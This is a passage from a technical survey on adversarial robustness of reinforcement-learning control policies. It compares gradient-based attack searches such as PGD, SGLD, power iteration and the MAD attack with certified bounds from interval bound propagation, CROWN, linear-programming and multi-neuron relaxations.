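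Running a search for more steps can show whether it has converged. Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust Atari networks with both 10 and 50 steps of PGD, and the longer attack did not reduce the rewards further. This suggests that 10 steps were enough for those networks. The evidence is limited because their attack starts at s and they give a typical step size of ε/K, where K is the number of steps. If both tests used that step size, the longer search took smaller steps but could move no farther from s.

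### Power iteration

Power iteration uses the curvature of the divergence around s. Miyato and colleagues used it in virtual adversarial training, which trains classifiers to be less sensitive to small input changes, and Andam and colleagues apply it to policies.

For a small displacement δ, the divergence is approximately quadratic:

R(s + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ H δ, with H = J(s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ J(s)

The gradient is zero at s, but at s + ζd, where d is a random direction and ζ is a very small number, it is approximately ζHd, where H is the curvature matrix. This gradient is tiny, but the method needs only its direction, which is approximately that of Hd. One ordinary gradient calculation therefore replaces computing H, the step that would make a second-order method computationally demanding.

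In the version that Andam and colleagues describe, the program draws d from a normal distribution and computes the gradient at s + ζd, with ζ around 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. The signs of the gradient's coordinates become the new d. After one or more rounds, the program evaluates the divergence at s + εd, which is a corner of the box.

With one action dimension, one round finds the best direction under the quadratic approximation. Suppose the mean action rises by 3 per unit of the first coordinate and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The gradient at any nearby point is then a multiple of (3, −1). Its signs are (+, −) or (−, +), depending on the random start, and either corner shifts the mean action by 4ε, the largest shift possible under the approximation.

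The search is harder for a robot with several motors, because the matrix H combines the slopes of several actions and the result of one round depends on the random start. Standard power iteration rescales d after each round instead of taking signs, and repeated multiplication by H turns d towards the direction of greatest curvature. In the version with signs, once d is a corner, further rounds never lower the quadratic estimate, but d can settle on a corner that is not the best one.

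Andam and colleagues compared the methods by tracking their estimates while training a policy with convex relaxation. One round of power iteration gave a higher estimate than ten steps of SGLD, although both stayed far below the certified bound. Both estimates are lower bounds on the same maximum, so the higher one is closer to it, whatever its value. The comparison covers only one training setup, and the result could differ with another β or for a policy whose output bends sharply inside the box.

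Power iteration uses only the slopes next to s, so it cannot account for such bends. A PGD search that starts from the corner power iteration finds could account for them, but it would need more gradient computations.

None of these methods can find a change if the gradient is zero at every point they evaluate. A tanh unit with an input of 10 outputs a number so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, and its computed slope is 0. A larger move might bring the unit back into its sensitive range, but the gradient does not indicate this. Starting points spread across the whole box are more likely to land in that range than a search that begins near s. Training against a search could even push a policy into this zero-gradient state, because doing so would lower the penalty whether or not the policy had become more stable.

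### The maximal action difference attack

The same search can test a policy after training. In the maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary runs SGLD at each time step of an episode and shows the agent the observation it finds. The search maximises the KL divergence for a PPO policy and the squared distance between the two actions for DDPG.

Earlier attacks on continuous-control policies used a critic, a second network that estimates the return following each action, to find an observation that makes the policy output an action with a low estimate. These attacks fail if the critic is inaccurate or gives misleading gradients. The MAD attack needs only the policy, so it can also be used on policies trained with PPO, which does not train a critic that scores individual actions.

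It also targets the whole action distribution, because moving the mean shifts all the actions together. An attack that lowers the probability of one sampled action may have little effect in a continuous action space, because the agent can draw a neighbouring action that does almost the same thing.

The published procedure differs from the SGLD formula only in that each step uses the sign of the gradient plus noise, so every coordinate moves by exactly η unless it reaches a limit. At the true state the gradient is zero, which makes the first step a random move of ±η in every coordinate. In later steps, β determines how often the noise reverses the gradient's sign. Since the update no longer depends on the gradient's size, the convergence results for SGLD do not apply.

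The attack was sometimes very effective against ordinary PPO policies. On Hopper, it reduced the average episode reward from 3,168 to 1,505, while random perturbations of the same size reduced it to 2,915. On Humanoid, the attack reduced the reward from 5,271 to 1,140, while random perturbations did not lower it. *ATLA robust RL*, the code release for a 2021 paper on learned adversaries by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, describes a similar result for Ant at a radius of 0.15. The reward falls from over 5,000 to around 1,500 under MAD, but stays above 5,000 under random perturbations.

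On Walker2d, however, the reward fell only from 4,620 to 4,469. Another attack in the same tests, based on the estimated effect of each perturbation on the return, reduced the reward to 914, so the policy was not robust. Either the MAD search missed the largest action changes, or the changes it found did little harm.

### A reported error in the noise

According to Andam and colleagues, the code released with the 2020 paper scales the SGLD noise incorrectly, so the noise nearly disappears when the steps are small. They expect the error to matter most early in training, when the permitted radius is close to zero and the steps are shortest. The search then behaves almost like plain gradient ascent, which cannot leave s.

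The arithmetic of the update supports their concern. For the earlier example policy with σ = 0.1, ten gradient steps could enlarge a nudge about a million times. If the radius is one hundredth of its final value and the steps shrink in proportion, the same ten steps enlarge it by only about a third. If the initial noise is negligible, the final displacement and the penalty are negligible too.

The severity of the error depends on whether the training code also takes the sign of the noisy gradient, as the published MAD procedure does. If it does, even extremely weak noise produces a full-length first step in every coordinate, because the step depends only on the sign of the noise. The wrong scale would then mainly change how often the noise reverses later steps. Andam and colleagues' formula for the faulty update has no sign function, and without one their explanation holds.

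The error cannot have disabled the search throughout training. The Humanoid policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with SGLD kept a reward of 6,074 under the strongest attack in their tests, compared with 884 for ordinary PPO. If the search had always returned the true state, the penalty would have been zero and training would have produced an ordinary PPO policy. Correct noise might still have produced a better policy or changed the result of the comparison with convex relaxation.

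Andam and colleagues also say that later projects inherited the error, because researchers built each new method on the code of an earlier one. The code for WocaR-RL, a 2022 training method, builds on the ATLA code, which builds on the 2020 code, as the documentation of *ATLA robust RL* confirms. The faulty lines were therefore probably copied, but they affect only results that rely on SGLD. The ATLA collection's baseline for robust training is a set of released SA-PPO policies, whose file names indicate that their penalty came from convex relaxation instead.

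## The case for certified upper bounds: convex relaxation

A search of B(s) can miss the worst observation without any sign that it has. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from image classification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They allowed each pixel of a handwritten "eight" to change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image from this search as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a "two".

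A certified upper bound from convex relaxation holds for every observation in B(s), including those that a search misses because of many peaks or zero gradients.

### Why train against an upper bound

Zhang and colleagues offer convex relaxation as an alternative to SGLD for computing their training penalty. Let U(θ) be the certified upper bound at some state for a policy with network weights θ. Then

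worst-case action divergence ≤ U(θ)

holds after every training update. If training brings U(θ) down to 0.1, the true maximum at that state is at most 0.1 as well, an assurance that a penalty from a search cannot give.

The bound is also easy to train with. For a fixed perturbation set, U(θ) is a function of the weights made of sums, products and simple activation functions. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a transformed neural network. Backpropagation can therefore compute its gradient with respect to θ, and training needs no inner search.

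Minimising the upper bound does not guarantee that training minimises the original penalty, although they also write that it does. U(θ) could fall from 5 to 4 in the same update that raises the true maximum from 0.2 to 0.3. The inequality starts to constrain the policy only when the bound becomes small.

Another objection is that a loose bound penalises the policy for action changes that no observation in B(s) causes. Training might then remove useful responses to the input to reduce a bound that was mostly error. Defenders of relaxation reply that training can also reduce the error, since it changes the network being bounded.

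The best early evidence for this reply comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with interval bound propagation. This relaxation needs the least computation and is usually the loosest, and they compared it with training methods that used tighter ones. They measured the share of test images for which a solver could not prove that the classification stays correct under every permitted perturbation. On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3, this share fell from 19.32 percent for the best earlier method to 8.05 percent. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, it fell from 78.22 to 67.96 percent, which still left about two thirds of the photographs without a proof. The solver was exact where time allowed, so the improvement does not merely reflect the bound used in training.

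To get this result, Gowal and colleagues slowly raised the radius from 0 and the weight on the certified part of the loss from 0 to one half. They report that training with these intervals was unstable without such measures. Zhang and colleagues similarly raise the radius linearly over the first three quarters of PPO training.

### What the relaxation replaces

Layer k of the network computes the weighted sums z_k = W_k x_{k−1} + b_k and applies an activation function σ to each of them, so that x_k = σ(z_k). Here x₀ is the observation, W_k is a matrix of weights and b_k is a vector of constants. The last layer has no activation function. The task is to maximise one of the network's outputs over all x₀ in B(s), with these equations as constraints.

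Such a problem is easy if the constraints describe a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points. The box B(s) and the linear equations describe convex sets, but the equation x = σ(z) does not. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the points (z, x) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are permitted. The point halfway between them, (0, 0.5), is not permitted, because a ReLU outputs 0 when its input is 0.

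Convex relaxation replaces the ReLU's equation with a convex region that contains the whole curve. If the input ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). With l = -1 and u = 1, for example, the relaxed problem permits an output of 0.5 for an input of 0, where the true output is 0, so its maximum can exceed the true one.

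Drawing the triangle requires l and u, so every method of this kind must first bound the inputs of the hidden neurons.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every neuron an interval with a centre c and a radius r. For the observation, the centre is s and the radius is ε in every coordinate. Each layer then takes three steps:

1. Compute the intervals of the weighted sums: c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.
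2. Apply the activation function to both ends, which gives the interval from σ(c′ − r′) to σ(c′ + r′). This is correct for any increasing function, including ReLU and tanh.
3. Take the midpoint and half the width of the new interval as the centre and radius for the next layer.

The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, each input lies at whichever end of its range raises the sum. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no constant, and its inputs have centres 1 and 0.5 and a radius of 0.1 each. The centre of the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and its radius is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The sum therefore lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and the output of a tanh unit lies between about 0.834 and 0.947.

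For a neuron in the first hidden layer, this interval is exact because each coordinate of the observation can vary independently within the box. In later layers it usually isn't exact, because the inputs are hidden neurons that all depend on the same observation, but IBP treats them as if each could vary independently within its interval.

For example, suppose the observation is a single number x between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons both compute x + 2, which is always positive, so the activation changes nothing and each output lies between 1 and 3. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0. But IBP gets an interval from −2 to 2, because it subtracts the highest value of one output from the lowest value of the other, and vice versa.

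With more neurons, the reachable combinations of hidden values form a slanted or curved shape. IBP replaces this shape with the smallest upright box around it, and most corners of that box correspond to no observation.

### CROWN: two lines per neuron

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the observation. It encloses the activation curve of each neuron between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, these are

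upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: αz, with α between 0 and 1

The upper line connects the two ends of the curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and any α in the permitted range keeps it below the curve. If the input is always positive, both lines equal z, and if it is always negative, both equal 0. In both cases, the relaxation is exact for that neuron.

The next stage is back-substitution, which carries the lines back to the observation. To find an upper bound on one output of the network, CROWN proceeds as follows:

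1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each hidden output by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Express the inputs of those neurons as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms to obtain new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the observation remains. The result has the form output ≤ a·ŝ + d, where a is a vector of weights and d is a constant.
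5. Maximise this expression over the box, which gives a·s + d + ε Σ|aᵢ|.

The last step uses the formula that solves the problem for a policy without hidden layers. If B(s) is an ℓ2 ball instead of a box, the Euclidean length of a replaces Σ|aᵢ|. The same steps give a lower bound on the output if we exchange the two lines and subtract the last term.

Consider an observation x between −1 and 3 and an output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 4). By IBP, the first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 3 and 7, so the output lies between −7 and 0. In CROWN, the upper line of the first unit is 0.75(x + 1), and the second unit is always on and equals x + 4. Back-substitution gives

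output ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − (x + 4) = −0.25x − 3.25

which is largest at x = −1, where it equals −3. With α = 1 for the first unit, the lower bound is x − (x + 4) = −4. The true output ranges from −4 to −3, so CROWN is exact here and the interval from IBP is seven times too wide. The improvement comes from collecting terms: the x in the first unit mostly cancels the x in the second.

### Choosing the lower slope

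The usual rule for the lower line sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve, which is ½[αl² + (1 − α)u²]. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required both lines to have the same slope, u/(u − l). Zhang, Weng and colleagues found that choosing the slope freely increased the radius they could certify by up to 26 percent.

Choosing the relaxation with the smallest area at each neuron does not always give the best bound for the network. For example, the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between −1 and 1, CROWN with α at 0 or 1 gives an upper bound of 1, no better than IBP. With α at ½, the two lines are parallel and the bound falls to ½. It stays above 0 because CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, which allows two identical units to have different outputs for the same input. Methods that use more computation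 optimise the slopes for the particular output.

CROWN can be looser than IBP. If the output is −ReLU(x) and x ranges from −1 to 3, the rule sets α to 1, and CROWN's upper bound is the largest value of −x, which is 1. IBP gives 0, which is the true maximum. Both are valid upper bounds, so a program that computes both can keep the smaller one.

### Tanh units

Many control policies use tanh instead of ReLU. Andam and colleagues' example configuration for robust PPO, for instance, has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. Most certification methods before CROWN handled only ReLU, and a main purpose of CROWN was to extend certification to other activation functions.

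The S-shaped tanh curve bends upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If the input range is entirely positive, a tangent lies above the curve and can serve as the upper line, while the straight line between the two ends of the curve lies below it and can serve as the lower line. If the range is entirely negative, the tangent can serve as the lower line and the straight line between the ends as the upper line.

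A range that includes zero needs more care, because neither a tangent at an arbitrary point nor the line between the ends is certain to stay on one side of the curve. Zhang, Weng and colleagues draw the upper line from the left end of the curve so that it just touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The condition for d is

(tanh d − tanh l) / (d − l) = tanh′(d)

where tanh′ is the slope of the curve. The equation has no simple closed solution, but a program can solve it numerically. If d would lie beyond u, the line between the two ends is a valid upper line after all. The lower line is the mirror image, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

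For a range from −1 to 1, the upper line touches the tanh curve at d ≈ 0.46 and is never more than about 0.11 above it, whereas the upper line for a ReLU over the same range is 0.5 too high at zero. Tanh is easier to enclose when the range is moderate because the curve is almost straight there. For a range from −5 to 5, however, the error reaches about 0.96, and the line reaches 1.96 at the right end, although tanh never exceeds 1.

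The upper and lower bounding lines coincide for a ReLU that is always on or always off over its input range, but they never coincide for tanh. The bounds on a tanh policy are therefore always somewhat loose, however small the box.

### Cost and the cheaper hybrids

Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network, one for the centres and one for the radii. CROWN takes more, mainly because of how it bounds the hidden neurons. To draw the lines for the second hidden layer, it needs l and u for every neuron in that layer, which it gets by back-substituting from each neuron to the observation. It repeats this for each later hidden layer before bounding the outputs.

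CROWN-IBP avoids the repetition by taking the ranges of all hidden neurons from IBP and using back-substitution only for the final outputs. These ranges are wider, so the lines are less accurate, but the terms still cancel on the way back to the observation.

A Humanoid policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 17 outputs illustrates the difference. The counts below include one back-substitution for each lower bound and one for each upper bound.

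| Method | Source of the hidden ranges | Work for one state of the Humanoid policy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals, layer by layer | 2 forward passes |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP | 2 forward passes and 34 back-substitutions |
| CROWN | back-substitution from each hidden layer | 34 back-substitutions from the outputs and 128 shorter ones from the second hidden layer |

A ten-step gradient search needs roughly ten forward and ten backward passes, so IBP takes much less computation. The other two rows have higher counts, but a processor can carry out the back-substitutions together as a few matrix multiplications, so the running time grows much less than the count. Zhang and colleagues describe their version of the hybrid as only a few times slower than a forward pass. Full CROWN is still practical for checking a finished network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that it takes about one minute on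 a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

Zhang and colleagues chose the hybrid over plain IBP for training because other researchers had found IBP training unstable and hard to reproduce. Their schedule takes a weighted average of the two bounds and changes the weights as training proceeds. Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, so the guarantee holds throughout.

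Wong and Kolter arrived at a similar calculation through linear programming. If every ReLU is relaxed to its triangle, maximising an output becomes a linear program. Any permitted solution to its dual, a minimisation problem, gives an upper bound on the original maximum, and the best solution gives the tightest bound. As Gowal and colleagues explain, Wong and Kolter therefore fix a dual solution in advance and focus on computing good ranges for the hidden neurons. Evaluating their solution amounts to a backward pass through a "dual network" that uses the transposed weight matrices. For ReLU networks, the bound equals that of CROWN with parallel lines.

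Few reinforcement learning researchers program these steps themselves. The auto_LiRPA library takes a network and a perturbation set, applies the appropriate rule to each operation, and returns lower and upper bounds that one can backpropagate through. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2020, as did Andam and colleagues in 2026.

The library bounds whatever box the user specifies, which may not be the relevant one. According to Andam and colleagues, the original code for WocaR-RL, the 2022 training method, computes action ranges by IBP with a radius of 0.01 in every environment. Those ranges don't cover the perturbations of up to 0.075 that researchers usually test on Hopper. Andam and colleagues' reimplementation raises the radius during training and lets the user choose between IBP, CROWN and CROWN-IBP.

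### How looseness grows with the radius

For ReLU networks, CROWN's bounds are exact in a small enough box, provided that no neuron's input is exactly zero at s. Each ReLU then stays on or off throughout B(s), so the network is linear there. As the radius grows, more neurons have input ranges that include zero, and the error at each of them increases.

Suppose the input of a ReLU equals 1 at the true state and its range has a radius of 10ε. At ε = 0.05, the range is from 0.5 to 1.5, and the relaxation is exact. At ε = 0.2, the range is from −1 to 3, and the upper line is 0.75 too high at zero. At ε = 0.4, the range is from −3 to 5, and the error at zero is 1.875, so doubling the radius multiplies the error by 2.5.

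With tanh, the error is never exactly zero, but for narrow ranges it shrinks at least as fast as the square of the width. Halving a small radius halves the action change and cuts the error to a quarter or less. The relative error of the CROWN bound therefore approaches zero as the box shrinks.

IBP does not improve in this way. In the example where one neuron subtracts two copies of x + 2, the IBP interval is four times as wide as the radius, whatever the radius, although the true output is always 0. More generally, halving a small radius halves both the true range of an output and the width of the IBP interval, so the ratio between them barely changes.

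### How looseness grows with depth

The cost of ignoring shared inputs multiplies from layer to layer. This is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, with 64 inputs, 64 neurons per layer, and random weights that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/8. The absolute weights of each neuron add up to about 6.4, so each layer multiplies the IBP radius by 6.4:

- After one layer, the radius is 6.4ε, which is exact.
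- After two layers, it is about 41ε.
- After three layers, it is about 260ε.

The true radius stays near 6.4ε throughout because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. IBP therefore overstates it by a factor of about 6 after two layers and about 40 after three. CROWN is exact at every depth here because the network has no activation functions to relax.

In a real policy, the activation functions narrow some of the intervals. A ReLU removes the negative part of a range, and tanh limits every output to between −1 and 1. Training against IBP reduces the growth of the intervals further by favouring weights whose contributions do not have to cancel. The classifiers of Gowal and colleagues had tight bounds despite their size because they were trained this way.

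CROWN's bounds also loosen with depth, but for a different reason. The lines in each layer depend on the ranges from earlier layers, so overestimating a range early in the network makes later lines worse, which widens the later ranges. CROWN-IBP is affected more because its ranges come from IBP.

### From action intervals to a bound on divergence

All of these methods give an interval for each output of the network, whereas the PPO penalty needs a bound on KL divergence. Andam and colleagues give the formula for a Gaussian policy with independent noise in each action dimension. Let the mean action in dimension i be μᵢ at the true state, let the certified interval run from Lᵢ to Hᵢ, and let σᵢ² be the variance of the noise. Then

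KL ≤ ½ Σᵢ max[(Lᵢ − μᵢ)², (Hᵢ − μᵢ)²] / σᵢ²

The maximum selects the end of each interval that is farther from μᵢ. (Andam and colleagues write "approximately equal", but with certified intervals the right-hand side is a true upper bound.)

Suppose a policy has two action dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each and mean actions of 0.1 and −0.2 at the true state. If a relaxation proves that the first mean stays between −0.1 and 0.5 and the second between −0.5 and 0, then the means can move by at most 0.4 and 0.3. The bound is therefore ½ × (0.4² + 0.3²)/0.5² = 0.5.

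For a DDPG policy, the square root of the summed squares bounds the Euclidean distance between the two actions. With the same intervals, that distance is at most √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

This step adds looseness even if the intervals are exact, because the bound is computed as if one observation moved every mean action to the farther end of its interval. In the example, one observation might move the first mean to 0.5 and the second to 0, giving a KL divergence of 0.4. Another might move them to −0.1 and −0.5, giving 0.26. If no other observation gives a larger divergence, the true maximum is 0.4, a fifth below the bound.

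When the intervals are exact, this error inflates the bound by at most a factor equal to the number of action dimensions. This is because some observation attains the largest single term in the sum, and the other terms cannot reduce the divergence there. The factor is at most 3 for Hopper, which has three motors, and could in principle reach 17 for Humanoid.

### Action certificates

With a finite list of actions, a relaxation can prove something stronger than a limit on the change. For every action a other than the DQN's choice a* at the true state, the relaxation gives an upper bound uₐ such that

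Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ uₐ for every ŝ in B(s)

If every uₐ is below zero, a* has the highest score at every permitted observation. The state then has an action certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the agent's choice.

In training, Zhang and colleagues replace the inner maximum of their DQN penalty with these bounds, so each state contributes

max { largest uₐ, −c }

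where c is again the small positive constant at which the penalty stops rewarding a wider lead. Suppose there are two alternatives to a*, with bounds of −0.3 and 0.2. The first can never overtake a*, but the relaxation has not ruled out the second, so the state adds 0.2 to the penalty. Once training has pushed the second bound below zero as well, the state has a certificate.

Subtracting the action scores before bounding them can give a tighter bound than bounding each score separately. Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit h between 0 and 1, the score for going left is 10h + 1, and the score for going right is 10h. Bounded separately, left scores at least 1 and right scores at most 10, so the bounds allow right to lead by as much as 9. If we subtract the formulas first, h cancels and right always trails by 1. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the comparison in this way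 to tighten IBP for classifiers. Back-substitution has the same effect if it starts from the difference between the scores.

An action certificate also gives a limited guarantee about reward. If a perturbation does not change the action, it does not change the reward at that step or the probability of each next state. Zhang and colleagues point out that if every action in a test episode is certified, no permitted perturbation can change the total reward for that episode, given its starting conditions. Proving this for every possible start is impractical because the environment chooses the start at random.

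The guarantee takes a lot of computation when some states have no certificate. At each of those states, several actions may be possible, and each leads to a different continuation. With two possible actions at each of 20 such states, finding the worst total reward would take about a million runs.

Continuous actions have no equivalent certificate, because almost any perturbation moves the mean action slightly. The relaxation can only certify that the movement stays below some distance. A guarantee on reward would also require a model of how the environment responds to slightly different actions, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

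## The case for paying more for tighter or exact bounds

A certified bound proves safety only if it is smaller than the action change the application can tolerate. In the earlier example, the search found a change of 0.2 and the certified bound was 0.5, so neither result showed whether a robot that tolerates a change of 0.3 was safe. Researchers in neural network verification argue that in such cases the computation should continue until it produces either a proof or a counterexample.

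Loose bounds can also distort comparisons between networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested two digit classifiers of the same size at the same radius, one trained against PGD attacks and the other with a convex relaxation. Wong and Kolter's fast bound left 71 percent of the test images without a certificate for the first network and 18 percent for the second, so the first looked about four times as fragile. With a slower solver, they found that the true figure is between 16 and 34 percent for the first network and 14 percent for the second, so the two may be almost equally robust.

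### Optimising the slopes

The improvement that needs the least extra computation keeps CROWN's two lines per neuron but chooses better slopes for the lower lines. CROWN sets each slope α by a fixed rule that is the same for every output. α-CROWN starts from slopes set this way and uses gradient descent to reduce the upper bound on one particular output.

An earlier example had the output −ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 3, where CROWN's rule sets the slope α to 1 and gives an upper bound of 1. For any α, the bound is the largest value of −αx over this range, which is α. Gradient descent therefore moves α to 0, which lowers the bound to 0, the true maximum.

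Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can stop after any number of gradient steps. Each step takes roughly one CROWN calculation and one backward pass through it. In α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines several of the methods in this section, the same steps also tighten the ranges of the hidden neurons.

In general, α-CROWN does not reach the exact answer. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, even the best slope gives an upper bound of ½, although the true maximum is 0.

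### The triangle linear program

CROWN uses a single lower line for each undecided neuron, meaning one whose computed input range includes both negative and positive values. A linear program can enforce both lower edges of the triangle at once. Its bound is at least as tight as CROWN's for any choice of slopes, because the region between CROWN's two lines always contains the triangle.

The triangles depend on the ranges of the hidden neurons, and the tightest version of the method solves a separate linear program for each end of each range. For a ReLU policy with Humanoid's 17 outputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this takes 128 programs for the second hidden layer and 34 for the outputs at every state. Salman and colleagues estimate that checking ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take about 100,000 programs. Solving them one after another, at ten seconds each, would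 take about 11 days.

A solver finds the exact maximum of the relaxed problem, which can still be higher than the network's maximum. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the solver returns ½ again, because at x = 0 the triangles allow an output of ½ for one unit and 0 for the other.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much tighter relaxations of this kind could become. They showed that the verifiers based on linear programming at the time, including CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, all enclose each nonlinear unit in its own convex region. For a ReLU the smallest such region is a triangle, so none of these methods can beat the tightest linear program built from these triangles. They also proved that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same bound as that program.

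They then computed this best possible bound on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for handwritten digits and networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure bounds the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some permitted perturbation. PGD gives a lower bound on this share, and the last two columns give upper bounds.

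| Training | Radius | PGD | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangle program | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained against PGD, the gap between the attack and Wong and Kolter's bound was about 55 percentage points. The best triangle program reduced it to about 46 points, leaving more than four fifths of it. The mixed-integer solver proved that no permitted perturbation could change the result for at least 65.63 percent of the images, while the triangle program proved this for only 38.41 percent. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 points of the remaining gap, and weak attacks cannot explain all of it.

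A second experiment included convolutional networks and networks with up to nine hidden layers. For ten digits and ten colour photographs, Salman and colleagues compared the largest radius they could certify with the smallest at which PGD found an error. On digits, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with a relaxation. On photographs, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. PGD may have missed the nearest error, which would make these ratios larger.

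The experiments covered image classifiers, and the gap could be narrower for a small control policy. Salman and colleagues also note that some applications can tolerate a loose bound, and that a loose relaxation can still help in training. To get past the barrier, they suggest accounting for the relationships between neurons in the same layer, or splitting the problem at undecided neurons.

### Constraints on several neurons

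Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example of what the triangle misses. A network can compute the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as

x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and we want an upper bound on x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 1. The input of the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation permits any output up to ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, this limit is ½, so the bound on the whole expression is 1.5. But since x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, the output of the ReLU can never exceed 1 − x₂. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to 1, which is exact.

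Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, so writing the function as a different ReLU network does not solve the problem.

The extra constraint works because it uses x₂ directly, whereas the triangle uses only the difference x₁ − x₂. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed such constraints for single neurons. Its fast propagation algorithm verified more cases than the strongest method that relies on triangles alone.

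Another approach, k-ReLU (Singh et al., 2019), encloses up to k undecided neurons in one joint region. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes its bounds as "correlation-aware". For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a joint region for both units can keep their outputs equal, which gives the exact bound of 0. For the network that computes the larger of two numbers, k-ReLU gives a bound of 1.5, the same as the triangle relaxation, because only one neuron is undecided.

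The amount of computation depends on how many groups of neurons the linear program covers. A layer of 64 undecided neurons contains 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so practical methods use only some of them. Each joint region also needs more constraints than separate triangles do, which makes the program slower to solve.

Even unlimited groups within a layer do not make the bounds exact. Mao and colleagues prove this with a network whose first layer turns a square of inputs into pairs (u₁, u₂) of non-negative numbers. The possible pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

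|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The smallest value over the possible pairs is 1. A convex region that contains both (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression equals 0. Any convex relaxation that works layer by layer therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant can make this error arbitrarily large.

Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that jointly enclose any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network. They insert layers that copy their inputs unchanged to separate the two parts of the network that the relaxation would have to consider together. The result also holds for tanh. It shows that every such relaxation fails badly on some network, but not how large the error is for any particular policy.

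Multi-neuron relaxations have a theoretical advantage over single-neuron ones. For every continuous piecewise linear function, there is a ReLU network that computes it and has exact bounds under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. With single-neuron relaxations, this is possible only for functions of one variable. The construction does not directly help a verifier, because it builds the exact bounds into the network, which requires knowing them beforehand.

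### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations capture relationships between neurons through products of their values. A ReLU with input z and output x satisfies x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x(x − z) = 0, where the last condition forces x to equal either 0 or z. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed replacing each product of two variables with a new variable and arranging the new variables in a matrix M. If the entries are true products, M is always positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Requiring only that M be positive semidefinite, rather than requiring its entries to be true products, makes the problem convex.

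The matrix has a row for every observation coordinate and every hidden neuron, plus one for constants. For Humanoid's 376 coordinates and 128 hidden neurons, it has 505 rows and 127,765 distinct entries, while the triangle program has a few hundred variables.

The extra computation does not always give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle program can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and that the semidefinite relaxation is tighter in other cases. Neither is exact in general, and the version they discuss handles only ReLU networks.

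### Why an exact answer is expensive

Once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear over the observations that produce that pattern, and one linear program finds the maximum over them. But the number of patterns can double with each undecided neuron, reaching about a million with 20 undecided neurons and about 3 × 10³⁸ with 128. A solver can skip many patterns because no observation produces them or because a bound rules out a whole group at once.

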